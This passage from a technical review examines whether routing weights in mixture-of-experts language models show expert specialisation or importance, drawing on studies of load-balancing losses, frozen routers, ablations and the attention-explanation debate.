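| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 |

The committee receives more than half of the weight in 15 of the 90 layers, and in 21 layers it consists of a single expert. The largest share is 70.5%, which goes to four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an average of 17.6% each. An even split among the six experts that run on a token would give each one 16.7%. The members therefore seem to stand out mainly because they rank highly in every domain, and much less because their weights are unusually large for an active expert.

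The overlap between domains is more impressive. For each pair of domains, Wang and colleagues compared the top k experts by average weight, again measuring overlap as the fraction of experts in the combined lists that appear in both. The mean was about 0.87 in all three models, which for lists of eight means between seven and eight shared experts. Overlap varied most in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the minimum was 0.53.

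Wang and colleagues also checked DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. Small committees appeared again, with 12.4% to 66.3% of the weight, so the pattern doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions. But in the 14 layers reported for both datasets, 24 of the 32 experts in the multiple-choice committees are missing from the web-text committees. The eight shared experts, each in a different layer, are still well above chance, since random committees of the same sizes would share about one expert in total. Their term "domain-invariant" therefore fits the nine domains of MMLU better than it fits text in general.

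To see what the committees do, Wang and colleagues looked for tokens that repeatedly activated the same expert in at least three domains. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, question marks and words such as "which", "what", "suppose", "the" and "in" went to committee members. Chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon were spread over many less-used experts, depending on context. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while the peripheral experts supply domain knowledge.

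The claim about syntax is plausible. The claim about reasoning goes further than the evidence, because question words are also common words with a grammatical function. If technical terms scatter across many experts depending on context, the peripheral experts collectively handle specialised vocabulary, but it doesn't follow that any one of them specialises in a subject.

Wang and colleagues also suppressed the committee's weights in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% in the shallow, middle and deep layers they highlight, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. These experts clearly affect the model's performance. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing random or equally active experts, so the drop can't be attributed to committee membership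 in particular.

### Whether a shared core leaves room for specialists

Some experts can specialise by subject even when a layer uses mostly the same experts for every subject. If a layer runs eight experts on every token, seven of them always the same and the eighth chosen by subject, the overlap between two subjects is 7/9, or 0.78. That is lower than the average that Wang and colleagues report, even though every subject has its own specialist. An overlap of 0.87 still leaves roughly one differing expert in every other layer for each pair of domains, and these differences add up over 48 layers.

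Their procedure presupposes some selectivity. Before looking for committees, they scored how well each domain's routing weights clustered apart from those of other domains, and kept only the domains that scored high enough.

Zhuo and colleagues studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the same models, with a measure better suited to detecting rare functions. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of about a million. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, they could divide each feature's activation among the experts that produced it. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the activation on average.

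All 128 experts in each layer dominated some features, and the ten with the most links to features held at most 30.1% of the links. In one layer, Zhuo and colleagues identified an expert for Java, one for the code of web pages, and one for geography and weather. This is compatible with the committees because a chart of average weights counts a feature of the word "the" each time the word occurs, while a count of features includes it only once, like a feature that appears once in a million tokens. A few experts can therefore do much of the routine processing while the rarer functions are spread over the whole layer. Zhuo and colleagues' evidence is observational, however, and a language model wrote the descriptions of the features.

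Two domains may also share an expert without sharing a computation. Zhou and colleagues found that different neurons within an expert rank highest for different subjects, and this held when they removed the size of the routing weights from their calculation. Two domains could therefore use the same committee of experts with identical weights but rely on different neurons within those experts.

### Solutions to the same problem

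Averages over nine broad domains give little information about single problems. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 30 problems from a mathematics competition, HMMT February 2025, with solutions written by 60 language models. They compared the experts that these solutions activated within each of three mixture-of-experts models. Comparing within a single model avoids the matching problem because the expert numbers always refer to the same network. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing choices, and computed the overlap between these sets.

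A solution's routing depended about as much on which model wrote it as on which problem it solved. Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same problem, and by about as much between one model's solutions to different problems. Only repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped considerably more.

The 60% overlap is hard to interpret by itself. Two random sets that each contain half of a layer's experts overlap by about 33%, and two that each contain three quarters overlap by about 60%. An 80% threshold produces large sets if the router spreads its tokens fairly evenly, so much of the overlap may be due to chance. The comparison between the conditions is more informative, but it probably also reflects confounding, since language models differ in how they format and phrase a long solution, and the router processes the phrasing along with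 the mathematics.

The test also covers only competition mathematics. It is evidence against the idea that each kind of problem has its own experts, but it doesn't show that mathematics and, say, law use the same ones.

### Prompts and generated text

Average expert use over a prompt may also be a poor guide to expert use during the response. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* reports an experiment in which Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, was given pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. One pair asked for different concepts in the same style, another for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and nothing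 in the routing during the prompt indicated which would happen.

*ELDR* (2026) appears to find the opposite. Its method for distributing requests among machines works only if the experts used on a prompt help predict those used on the reply. Over 1,000 requests per setting, expert use on the prompt correlated strongly with expert use on the reply in two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and somewhat less strongly in a third, GPT-OSS-120B. Some experts are used heavily on everything, so a useful baseline is the mean correlation between prompts and the replies to other requests, which was 0.18.

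Both results can be true. A coding prompt may predict quite well that the reply will use the experts that code usually uses, which is enough to choose a machine. The pairs given to Ling-mini had almost the same routing during the prompt phase, so there was hardly any difference from which to predict a later one. There were also only three kinds of pair, too few to estimate how often routing diverges this way.

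The late layers of gpt-oss-20b show a more extreme version of the same problem. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with a 2,500-token passage about the history of Wimbledon. The two texts activated almost the same experts in these layers while the model read them, but the patterns of expert activation diverged as it generated its answer to the question.

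They then tested whether the other experts were idle. They ran a single handwritten paragraph through the model, kept the 12 most used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, and removed the rest. On prompts from four subject areas, the model's prediction error (its negative log-likelihood) rose by less than 10%. When the text included generated replies, the error rose substantially. In a chart made from prompts alone, 20 experts in each of these layers would have looked nearly useless, although the model depends on them when it writes.

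They suggest the collapse happens because late layers mostly prepare the next output, and gpt-oss-20b begins its replies in much the same way whatever the question. The collapse was weaker without the chat template (the fixed formatting around a prompt), and they saw nothing comparable in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an instruction-tuned model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. If they are right, a similar effect may have enlarged the Standing Committees, because Wang and colleagues read the weights at the last token of a multiple-choice question, where the next token is probably one of the same four letters in every domain. This could explain only part of their result, since committees also appear in the early layers and on ordinary web text.

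## How the router's training shapes the weights

Even a carefully averaged chart of the weights may reflect the router's training more than what the modules do. Sceptics use three premises, each at least partly true, to argue that weight patterns are by-products of training and have little to do with function, but this conclusion doesn't follow from them. The first is that training penalises uneven use of the modules, so the weights come out flatter than the division of labour behind them. The second is that a router that only multiplies the hidden state by a table of numbers has to treat similar hidden states alike, so its selectivity comes from the layers before it. The third is that models with arbitrary routers predict text nearly as well as models with learned ones, so the learned pattern can't matter much.

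### How the balancing loss acts

If fᵢ is the plain fraction of tokens in a batch that select module i, and pᵢ is the module's average softmax weight, the load-balancing loss for M modules is

α M Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ

Training can't adjust fᵢ smoothly, because it is a count, so the pressure acts through pᵢ. The slope of the loss with respect to module m's score on a single token t is

(αM/N) · pₘ(t) · [fₘ − Σⱼ fⱼ pⱼ(t)]

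where N is the number of tokens in the batch. Training lowers the score when the bracket is positive and raises it when the bracket is negative.

Suppose 60% of a batch goes to the household assistant's memory module, 30% to perception and 10% to reasoning. For a token with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum in the bracket is 0.41. The bracket is then 0.19 for memory, −0.11 for perception and −0.31 for reasoning, so memory's score falls and the other two rise. This happens on every token in the batch, including tokens from questions that only the memory module can answer. The ordinary training objective pushes memory's score up on those questions, and the final weights are a compromise between the two effects.

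A balancing loss also makes the way work is divided among the modules depend on the mix of training data. If 60% of the questions are about the past, perfectly even use of the modules sends nearly half of those questions to perception or reasoning. *MoE Routing Testbed* avoids this conflict by giving its eight languages equal shares of the data. A household assistant's owner is unlikely to ask equal numbers of each kind of question, so a designer with named modules may not want this loss at all.

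### Why the size of the batch matters

The effect of the loss depends heavily on which tokens it covers. Suppose the assistant's router is perfectly selective, and a batch contains only questions about the past. Then f and p are both (1, 0, 0), and the loss (leaving out α) is 3 × 1 = 3, the maximum. If the batch instead contains equal numbers of perception, memory and reasoning questions, f and p are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the loss is 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1. A router with constant weights of 1/3 gets a loss of 1 in both cases. The loss therefore penalises the selective router relative to the constant one when it is computed over single-subject batches, but not over mixed batches.

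Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Demons in the Detail* that common training software computes the balancing loss on micro-batches, the few text sequences that one group of processors handles at a time. These sequences often come from a single domain. Qiu and colleagues combined the counts fᵢ from all the groups, so that the loss covered up to 512 sequences, and compared how often each expert ran on code, mathematics and literature. With micro-batches, the experts were used almost evenly on literature, and none ran on more than 15% of the code or mathematics tokens. With the large batch, many experts ran on more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. The sum of the selected experts' weights was also larger in every layer, so the scope of the balancing affects both the height of the bars and their pattern.

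A large batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, and either difference could explain the result. Qiu and colleagues separated the two by computing the loss on a random sample of the large batch's tokens, the size of a micro-batch. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error, which is lower for better models. Perplexity was 8.167 with micro-batches, 8.038 with the large batch and 8.041 with the small random sample, so the improvement came from the variety of the tokens. Weakening the micro-batch loss lowered perplexity only to 8.154.

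The timing of the change mattered too. In a longer run, of 100,000 steps, they switched between balancing over 2 sequences and over 512.

| Sequences covered by the loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Switching after only a tenth of training recovered little more than half of the difference. This fits earlier findings that routers settle early, so two models with the same final loss function can route inputs differently because of how their training began.

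*MoE Routing Testbed* supports the finding with 98 configurations of a small model. It scores specialisation as routing purity, the share of an expert's domain-specific tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over experts. It compares this with utilisation:

Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/M)

which is 1 when use is perfectly even. For the assistant with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, utilisation is 0.33 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.73. When the loss covered a single sequence, weakening it raised purity only at the cost of utilisation. When it covered more sequences, the model could have more of both. The choice among four balancing methods made much less difference than the scope.

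*MoE Routing Testbed* also tested models 35 times larger, with scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. Overall use was almost equally even in all three models, with a utilisation of about 0.96, but prediction improved as the scope grew, most of all on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics. Greater specialisation is a plausible explanation, although purity isn't available for ordinary training data.

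Some systems cap the number of tokens that an expert may process in a local batch and skip the rest. This can also suppress specialisation, even with a wide scope. In the testbed, strict caps lowered the highest purity that any configuration reached, and the losses from skipped tokens outweighed the benefits of specialisation.

The premise about flattening is therefore true, but it mainly explains why a chart might not show a division of labour. It gives little reason to dismiss a difference between subjects that appears despite the flattening. According to the conference version of *Demons in the Detail*, the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models use the large-batch loss. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which Zhuo and colleagues identified experts for Java and for web pages, was therefore trained in a way that leaves room for such experts. Qiu and colleagues' only evidence for specialisation is how often experts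 ran, and they acknowledge that they did not validate it more rigorously.

Other training terms can make the weights sharper instead of flatter. In *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a loss that rewards more discriminative routing. They report that it increased specialisation without reducing balance.

### Collapse onto a few experts

Without enough balancing, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues attributed this to the favoured experts training faster. *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) identifies a related cause. The router receives feedback only from the experts it selects, so the training signal doesn't show when an unselected expert would have done better on a token. A small early lead can therefore grow, and the tallest bars in the chart may belong to experts that gained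 that lead by chance.

Partial collapse can be harmless, although a model that uses only a single expert is no more powerful than one without experts. In *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained a small language model with four experts per layer, two of which ran on each text sequence. Without a balancing loss, the early and late layers collapsed, but perplexity was almost the same, at 10.674 compared with 10.667 with the loss. With only four experts there was little capacity to waste, so the result may not hold for a layer with hundreds.

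### Routers that follow the hidden state

The argument that routing reflects the preceding layers comes from *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. Let P be the router's table, with one row per expert, so that a token with hidden state h gets the scores Ph. Its Proposition 1 bounds the difference between two tokens' scores:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Here Π keeps only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. The first term is small if the two hidden states are close in the main directions, and the second is small if nearly all the variation lies in those directions. When both terms are small, the scores have to be similar.

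Suppose hidden states have three coordinates, memory's row in the table is (3, 0, 0), and perception's is (0, 3, 0). A token at (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) scores 3.0 for memory and 0.6 for perception, and a nearby token at (1.1, 0.2, 0.5) scores 3.3 and 0.6. But a distant token at (1.0, 0.2, −4) gets the same scores as the first, because both rows have a zero in the third coordinate. Similar hidden states therefore get similar scores, but very different hidden states can too.

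In the middle layers of five models, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that pairs of tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, while the scores of pairs with different hidden states ranged from similar to very different. They say in their abstract that similarity of hidden states is both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but the bound and the measurements support only "sufficient". Even that needs a small qualification, because the bound applies to scores, and a tiny difference in scores can change which expert runs when two are nearly tied for the last place in the top k.

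Proposition 2 connects this to load balancing. It treats each hidden state as the sum of a part μ that all tokens in the batch share and a part ξᵢ that differs between tokens and averages to zero:

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

It uses a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average softmax weights and an even split over E experts:

‖(1/N) Σᵢ softmax(Phᵢ) − 1/E‖²

When the scores are small, the softmax weight of expert e is approximately

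1/E + (sₑ − s̄)/E

where sₑ is the expert's score and s̄ is the mean score. Averaging over the batch removes the ξᵢ terms, which leaves only the scores that come from μ. The loss is then close to zero only if Pμ has nearly the same value for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax nor the top k, so the shared part no longer affects the routing.

This may explain the effect of batch size. In a batch of questions about the past, the feature "about the past" belongs to μ, so the balancing loss pushes the router away from using it, even though it should send these questions to memory. The router can use the feature in a mixed batch, where it belongs to ξᵢ instead.

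Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick looked for signs of suppression in existing models, but did not train models to test this explanation. In gpt-oss-20b, which had a balancing loss, tokens' hidden states shared more of a common direction in deeper layers, and the router responded less to that direction than to the next strongest ones. They found no such pattern in two models that balance without an auxiliary loss. This is only weak evidence about the loss's effect, because the models differed in other ways too. In Trinity-Mini-Base, one of the two, the hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so there was less of a shared direction to suppress.

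If the propositions are right, the selectivity in a chart is largely inherited from earlier layers. It still counts as selectivity, because any router has to base its choices on something in its input. Suppose the assistant's encoder gives questions about the past a distinctive hidden state, and the router uses it to send them to the memory module. The memory module trains on those questions and may become the only part of the system that can answer them. The system would then depend on the module for those answers, even though the encoder drew the distinction.

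The earlier layers train alongside the router and the experts, so the similarities between hidden states are not fixed in advance. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick regard specialisation as necessary for a model to use its parameters efficiently, and they do not conclude that the experts are redundant. They object to assuming that specialisation follows human categories such as mathematics or law.

### Frozen and random routers

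The seemingly strongest evidence that learned routing doesn't matter comes from models with untrained routers. Fan and colleagues compared a learned router with one frozen at its random starting values and one that drew new random values at every training step. In these runs, each token went to two of four experts. The baseline without experts had a wider feed-forward network, so it used the same number of parameters per token.

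| Router | Perplexity, Wikipedia in four languages | Perplexity, English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.907 | 22.632 |
| Frozen at random values | 9.810 | 22.687 |
| New random values at every step | 11.752 | 26.879 |
| No experts | 10.831 | 24.387 |

The frozen router performed as well as the learned one, as far as a single run per setting can show. The constantly changing router performed worse than having no experts. The frozen and changing routers were both random, but only the frozen one sent similar tokens to the same experts throughout training, so the experts could adapt to them. Fan and colleagues suggest that the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, also adapts to a frozen router by learning vectors that suit its fixed choices.

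When Fan and colleagues sent each language to its own expert, the model did no better than with a learned router. Perplexity was 11.716, against 11.605 for a learned router that also made one choice per sequence for the whole network. In the testbed, routing every token by language was the worst option, but routing only the most language-specific half of the tokens this way beat all the learned routers. A rule based on a human category may therefore help with tokens that fit the category but harm performance when applied to the rest.

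Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, ran similar comparisons on models with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 very small experts per layer. Their main router uses cosine routing, which projects each token into a 64-dimensional space where every expert has a learned point, then picks the experts whose points are closest in direction to the token's. They compared five versions of this router, including one that selects 12 experts at once and one that selects four at a time in three steps. All 15 runs ended with perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72.

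| Router | Perplexity | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned | 32.76 | 1 |
| Cosine, learned, about as many routing parameters as linear | 33.14 | 1 |
| Cosine, learned, 12 experts at once | 33.93 (mean 34.22) | 3 |
| No experts, same computation per token | 34.49 | 1 |
| Random and fixed | 35.03 | 1 |
| Hash (a fixed rule with nothing to learn) | 36.04 | 1 |

The cosine router's figure of 33.93 is the best of three runs. The random fixed router was 1.10 points worse than that run, and the hash router was 2.11 points worse. The best cosine run was only 0.56 points better than the network without experts, while the random fixed router was 0.54 points worse than that network. In this setting, adding experts therefore helped slightly with learned routing and hurt slightly with random fixed routing. The linear router did better than the best cosine run, but about two thirds of its advantage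 disappeared when the cosine router had a similar number of parameters.

"Equifinality" in the title refers to the similar results of the five learned cosine routers. These results are good evidence that the arrangement of routing steps matters little in small models of this kind, but much weaker evidence that the choice of expert doesn't matter. Ternovtsii and Bilak themselves cite a companion paper in which altering individual experts had large, selective effects.

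### Arbitrary and absent specialisation

Specialisation is arbitrary if training could just as well have produced a different division of labour. This is different from specialisation being absent, which means that the modules do the same thing or the system doesn't need them to differ. The success of a frozen router suggests that many divisions work about equally well, but it doesn't follow that the experts in the finished model are interchangeable.

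If an engineer randomly assigns all questions about the past to the second of the assistant's three identical modules before training, that module will probably become a memory module. If the first module had been given those questions, it would probably have become the memory module instead. Although the assignment is arbitrary, the system depends on it after training.

A fixed assignment is likely to produce functional specialisation only if the groups of inputs need different processing. If an engineer sends questions with an odd number of letters to one module and those with an even number to another, both modules receive the same mix of perception, memory and reasoning. Both have to learn all three, so they will probably develop much the same abilities, even though a chart of module use by odd and even letter counts would show perfect selectivity.

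Frozen routers tend to meet this condition better than the odd-and-even rule. Proposition 1 applies to any table P, including a random one, so a frozen linear router still sends similar hidden states to similar experts. A hash rule doesn't necessarily do this, which may be why hashing did worse than the random fixed router in Ternovtsii and Bilak's comparison.

They also compared experts between two training runs. For each expert, they listed the 20 vocabulary items that its output most favours, then searched the other run for the expert with the most similar list. In the single-step design, the best matches had an average overlap of 0.15, or about five shared items out of 20, but the experts' parameters were no more alike than expected by chance. This suggests that experts in different runs develop partly similar roles with different parameters.

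Ternovtsii and Bilak report an overlap about 500 times the random level, but their baseline of 0.0003 is roughly the overlap expected from a single pair of random lists. The best of 1,024 random lists from a vocabulary of 32,000 would overlap by about 0.03. The measured overlap is therefore closer to five times chance, which is still a meaningful difference.

### Changing the routes after training

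Randomising a router after training differs from training with a random one because the experts have already adapted to their inputs. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) took a trained image classifier with experts in every other layer, replaced one router at a time with a random one, and measured the classifier's performance without further training.

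Riquelme and colleagues found that performance depended strongly on the routers in the last two expert layers. For most of the intermediate layers, randomising the routing in one layer alone had little effect, but performance dropped quickly when they randomised more and more layers together, starting from the bottom. A layer that seems to work well without correct routing may therefore only be benefiting from correct routing in other layers.

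This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' results, because a model can train successfully with an arbitrary assignment and still fail when someone later replaces that assignment. The drop is evidence that the experts aren't interchangeable, at least in the layers where it occurs, but a test that scrambles every image patch at once doesn't show which expert serves which purpose.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* compares chosen experts with alternatives more finely. It describes each expert by the 128 main directions of the hidden states that the router sends to it. For a token, ρ is the fraction of the hidden state that a set of experts' directions leaves unexplained. The contribution of a further expert c to a set S is

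q(c | S) = [ρ(S) − ρ(S with c)] / ρ(S)

The comparison can go wrong if both the expert and the experts chosen before it change. Suppose the router's first choice leaves 20% of a token unexplained, and its second choice reduces this to 15%, a contribution of 0.25. On an alternative route, a poor first expert leaves 60%, and the second reduces this to 36%, a contribution of 0.40. The alternative second expert seems better only because the first left it more to explain. Placed after the router's first choice, it might reduce the 20% only to 17%, a contribution of 0.15.

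The same reversal occurred in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. In all 39 comparisons, the experts that the router ranked second or lower contributed less than the alternatives when whole routes changed, but more when the higher-ranked experts stayed fixed, by 0.001 to 0.039 on average. The chosen experts also overlapped with one another. In all 39 cases, the chosen expert's lead over the best unselected one was smaller when added to the router's actual higher-ranked experts than when added to other sets of the same size.

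This measure describes which tokens an expert receives, not what the expert does with them. Three identical modules behind a selective router could pass the same test. The paper's comparison of whole routes in 18 settings has the same limit. The router's choices are clearly related to the hidden state, but Proposition 1 would predict roughly the same of any linear router.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* also tested function more directly, by adding the next chosen expert while holding the routes fixed. The added expert lowered the error in predicting the next token in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Lower-ranked experts helped less. In layer 16 of OLMoE, the second-ranked expert lowered the error by 0.0906 and the eighth by 0.0030. Experts with similar inputs can therefore still contribute separately to the prediction.

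## Whether a high weight means a module matters

In the last layer of OLMoE, the experts that the router ranked higher also did more to improve the model's predictions. People who read weight charts tend to assume that this holds everywhere. If the household assistant's memory module has the tallest bar, they conclude that it matters most and that it does the remembering. Getting from the bar to this conclusion takes three steps:

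1. A module with a higher weight contributes more to the sum of the modules' outputs.
2. A module that contributes more to the sum has a larger effect on the system's behaviour.
3. A module with a large effect on a task performs that task's function.

### From weight to contribution

A module's contribution is its weight multiplied by its output, so it depends on the size of both. Suppose memory has a weight of 0.7 and returns a vector of length 1, while perception has a weight of 0.3 and returns a vector of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.7 and 1.5, so perception contributes about twice as much despite having less than half the weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made the same point about attention weights and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. Length is also an imperfect measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions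 can cancel out.

In practice, weight and contribution often go together. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, measured how far a layer's output moved when they set one expert's output to zero. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 routed experts per layer, the rank correlation between an expert's weight and this distance was between 0.56 and 0.74 in the five layers they tested. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1.) Some correlation is expected, because the distance is the weight times the length of the expert's output. Still, inferring contribution from weight seems roughly right for this model, and anyone who can log the weights can usually log the output lengths too.

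### From contribution to effect

A large contribution may have little effect if later layers don't use the part of the hidden state that it changes, or if other modules make the same change. When the system is close to a tie between two answers, even a small contribution may have a large effect.

In the first layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the size of an expert's contribution was almost unrelated to its importance for the model's output scores (rank correlation 0.08). In the other four layers, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.39. In OLMoE, the correlation became stronger only in the last layer.

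Two modest correlations don't guarantee a third. If weight correlates with contribution at r₁ and contribution correlates with importance at r₂, the correlation between weight and importance can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

In one of the Qwen layers, r₁ is 0.60 and r₂ is 0.35, which allows anything from −0.54 to 0.96.

Redundancy also makes effects hard to interpret. If the memory and reasoning modules both hold last week's book titles, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both leaves the assistant unable to name the books. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that counterfactual tests miss causes in this way whenever several causes are each sufficient for the effect.

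### From effect to function

Switching off the perception module stops the assistant from saying which book is missing from the shelf. The comparison fails because perception supplies one of the two lists of titles, so the failure doesn't show that perception compares them.

Comparing the drop with those on other tasks can also mislead. The perception module would look specialised for questions about missing books if the other test questions didn't involve photographs.

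### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of causal question, often called the rungs of a ladder. The table applies them to the memory module.

| Rung | Question | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does memory get more weight on questions about the past? | Logged weights | Its weight goes with this kind of question |
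| Intervention | Does accuracy on these questions fall without memory? | Accuracy with the module on and off | Switching it off changes accuracy under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would the assistant have answered this particular question correctly without memory? | The same input with the module off, and a rule for what else may change | The module mattered to this answer |

If w is the memory module's weight and y is the answer, measuring association means comparing p(y | w) with p(y), while intervening means comparing p(y) with p(y | do(f_memory = 0)). Here "do" means setting the module's output to zero rather than waiting for cases in which it happens to be low. The difference matters because of confounding. For example, clearly worded questions might get both a high memory weight and a correct answer, even if the memory module adds nothing.

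Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. A researcher may be able to predict refusal from a layer's activity even if the layer doesn't compute refusal. If altering the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal effect under the tested conditions, but it may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt. They also distinguish sufficiency from necessity, because a change that produces a behaviour may not be the only way to produce it.

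Counterfactual questions are easier to answer in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the network on the same photograph again with the memory module turned off. The result still depends on what else the researcher allows to change, such as whether the router can shift the memory module's weight to the other modules. It also may not hold for other photographs.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That estimate depended on assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, and some writers may use these words loosely. A chart of routing weights is on the lowest rung, even though the weights are part of the computation.

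### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a very similar argument in 2019 about attention, a mechanism that combines information from different words. In the recurrent networks of the time, which read a text in order, attention gave each word position a softmax weight and summed the weighted hidden states. The formula is the same as the one for modules, except that it weights word positions. Many papers showed the weights as heatmaps to explain a network's predictions.

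In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction was to a small change in the word, and how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. On film reviews, a recurrent network's weights agreed with the sensitivity measure at about 0.37 on Kendall's τ, so the two rankings put roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order. Agreement rose to about 0.65 when the network encoded each word separately. A recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each hidden state, so a high weight on the position of "waste" isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

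They also looked for very different weights that would give nearly the same prediction, and often found them. In one negative review, they could move the weight from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed the item with the highest weight, rescaled the remaining weights and compared the effect with that of removing a random item. Removing the top item usually changed the output more. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the network's decision. Ranking items by how sensitive the decision was to each weight often identified a smaller set whose removal would change the decision than ranking by weight did. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

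In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the test with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without training a network to produce them, and had left the rest of the network unchanged. The film reviews in their data averaged 179 words, and the network reduced each review to a single number, so it was unsurprising that many sets of weights gave the same result.

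Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights. They succeeded, although their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating network's weights. The original weights evidently contained useful information about the words, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

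"Attention is not not Explanation" also tested whether the networks needed learned attention weights. On one news dataset, the score was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights, so the paper excluded that dataset from the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Routing studies need the same check, since some models with frozen random routers predict text about as well as models with learned routers.

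The dispute led to more careful definitions but no clear winner. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the network reached its result. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) later modified the recurrent networks so that their weights tracked importance better. How much a weight reveals therefore depends on the system around it, so routing weights need to be tested separately.

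### An audit of routing statistics

Engineers often prune mixture-of-experts models, deleting experts to make the model smaller. A common method is to rank the experts by some statistic of their routing or activity and delete the lowest-ranked. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert at a single token.

They used OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five layers from each. Their four statistics were how often an expert runs, the average size of its output, its average routing weight when it runs, and how much its activations vary. This gave 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic. For each one, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text and followed the same procedure at each position:

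1. Rank the routed experts that run on the token by the statistic.
2. Set the top-ranked expert's output to zero and record how much the error in predicting the next token rises.
3. Restore that expert and do the same with the bottom-ranked one.
4. Subtract the second rise from the first.

If the statistic is a good guide, the difference should be positive on average. Engmann and colleagues report this difference as Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Because they ran 20 tests per model, they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. They also required a Wilcoxon test to give the same result. This test uses the ranks of the differences, so a few extreme tokens can't determine the outcome.

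None of the 60 combinations passed, and all the effect sizes were below 0.23. Another 15 tests ranked the experts by their routing weights on the token itself instead of an average. One of these counted as significant, in OLMoE's last layer, with d = 0.231 and p = 0.0013.

The table summarises the individual results, with 15 tests for each statistic.

| Statistic | Range of d | Tests with positive d | Mean d |
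|---|---|---|---|
| How often the expert runs | −0.131 to 0.163 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Average size of its output | −0.095 to 0.157 | 14 | 0.06 |
| Average routing weight when it runs | −0.095 to 0.129 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Variation in its activations | −0.098 to 0.222 | 12 | 0.06 |
| Routing weight on the token itself | −0.114 to 0.231 | 13 | 0.08 |

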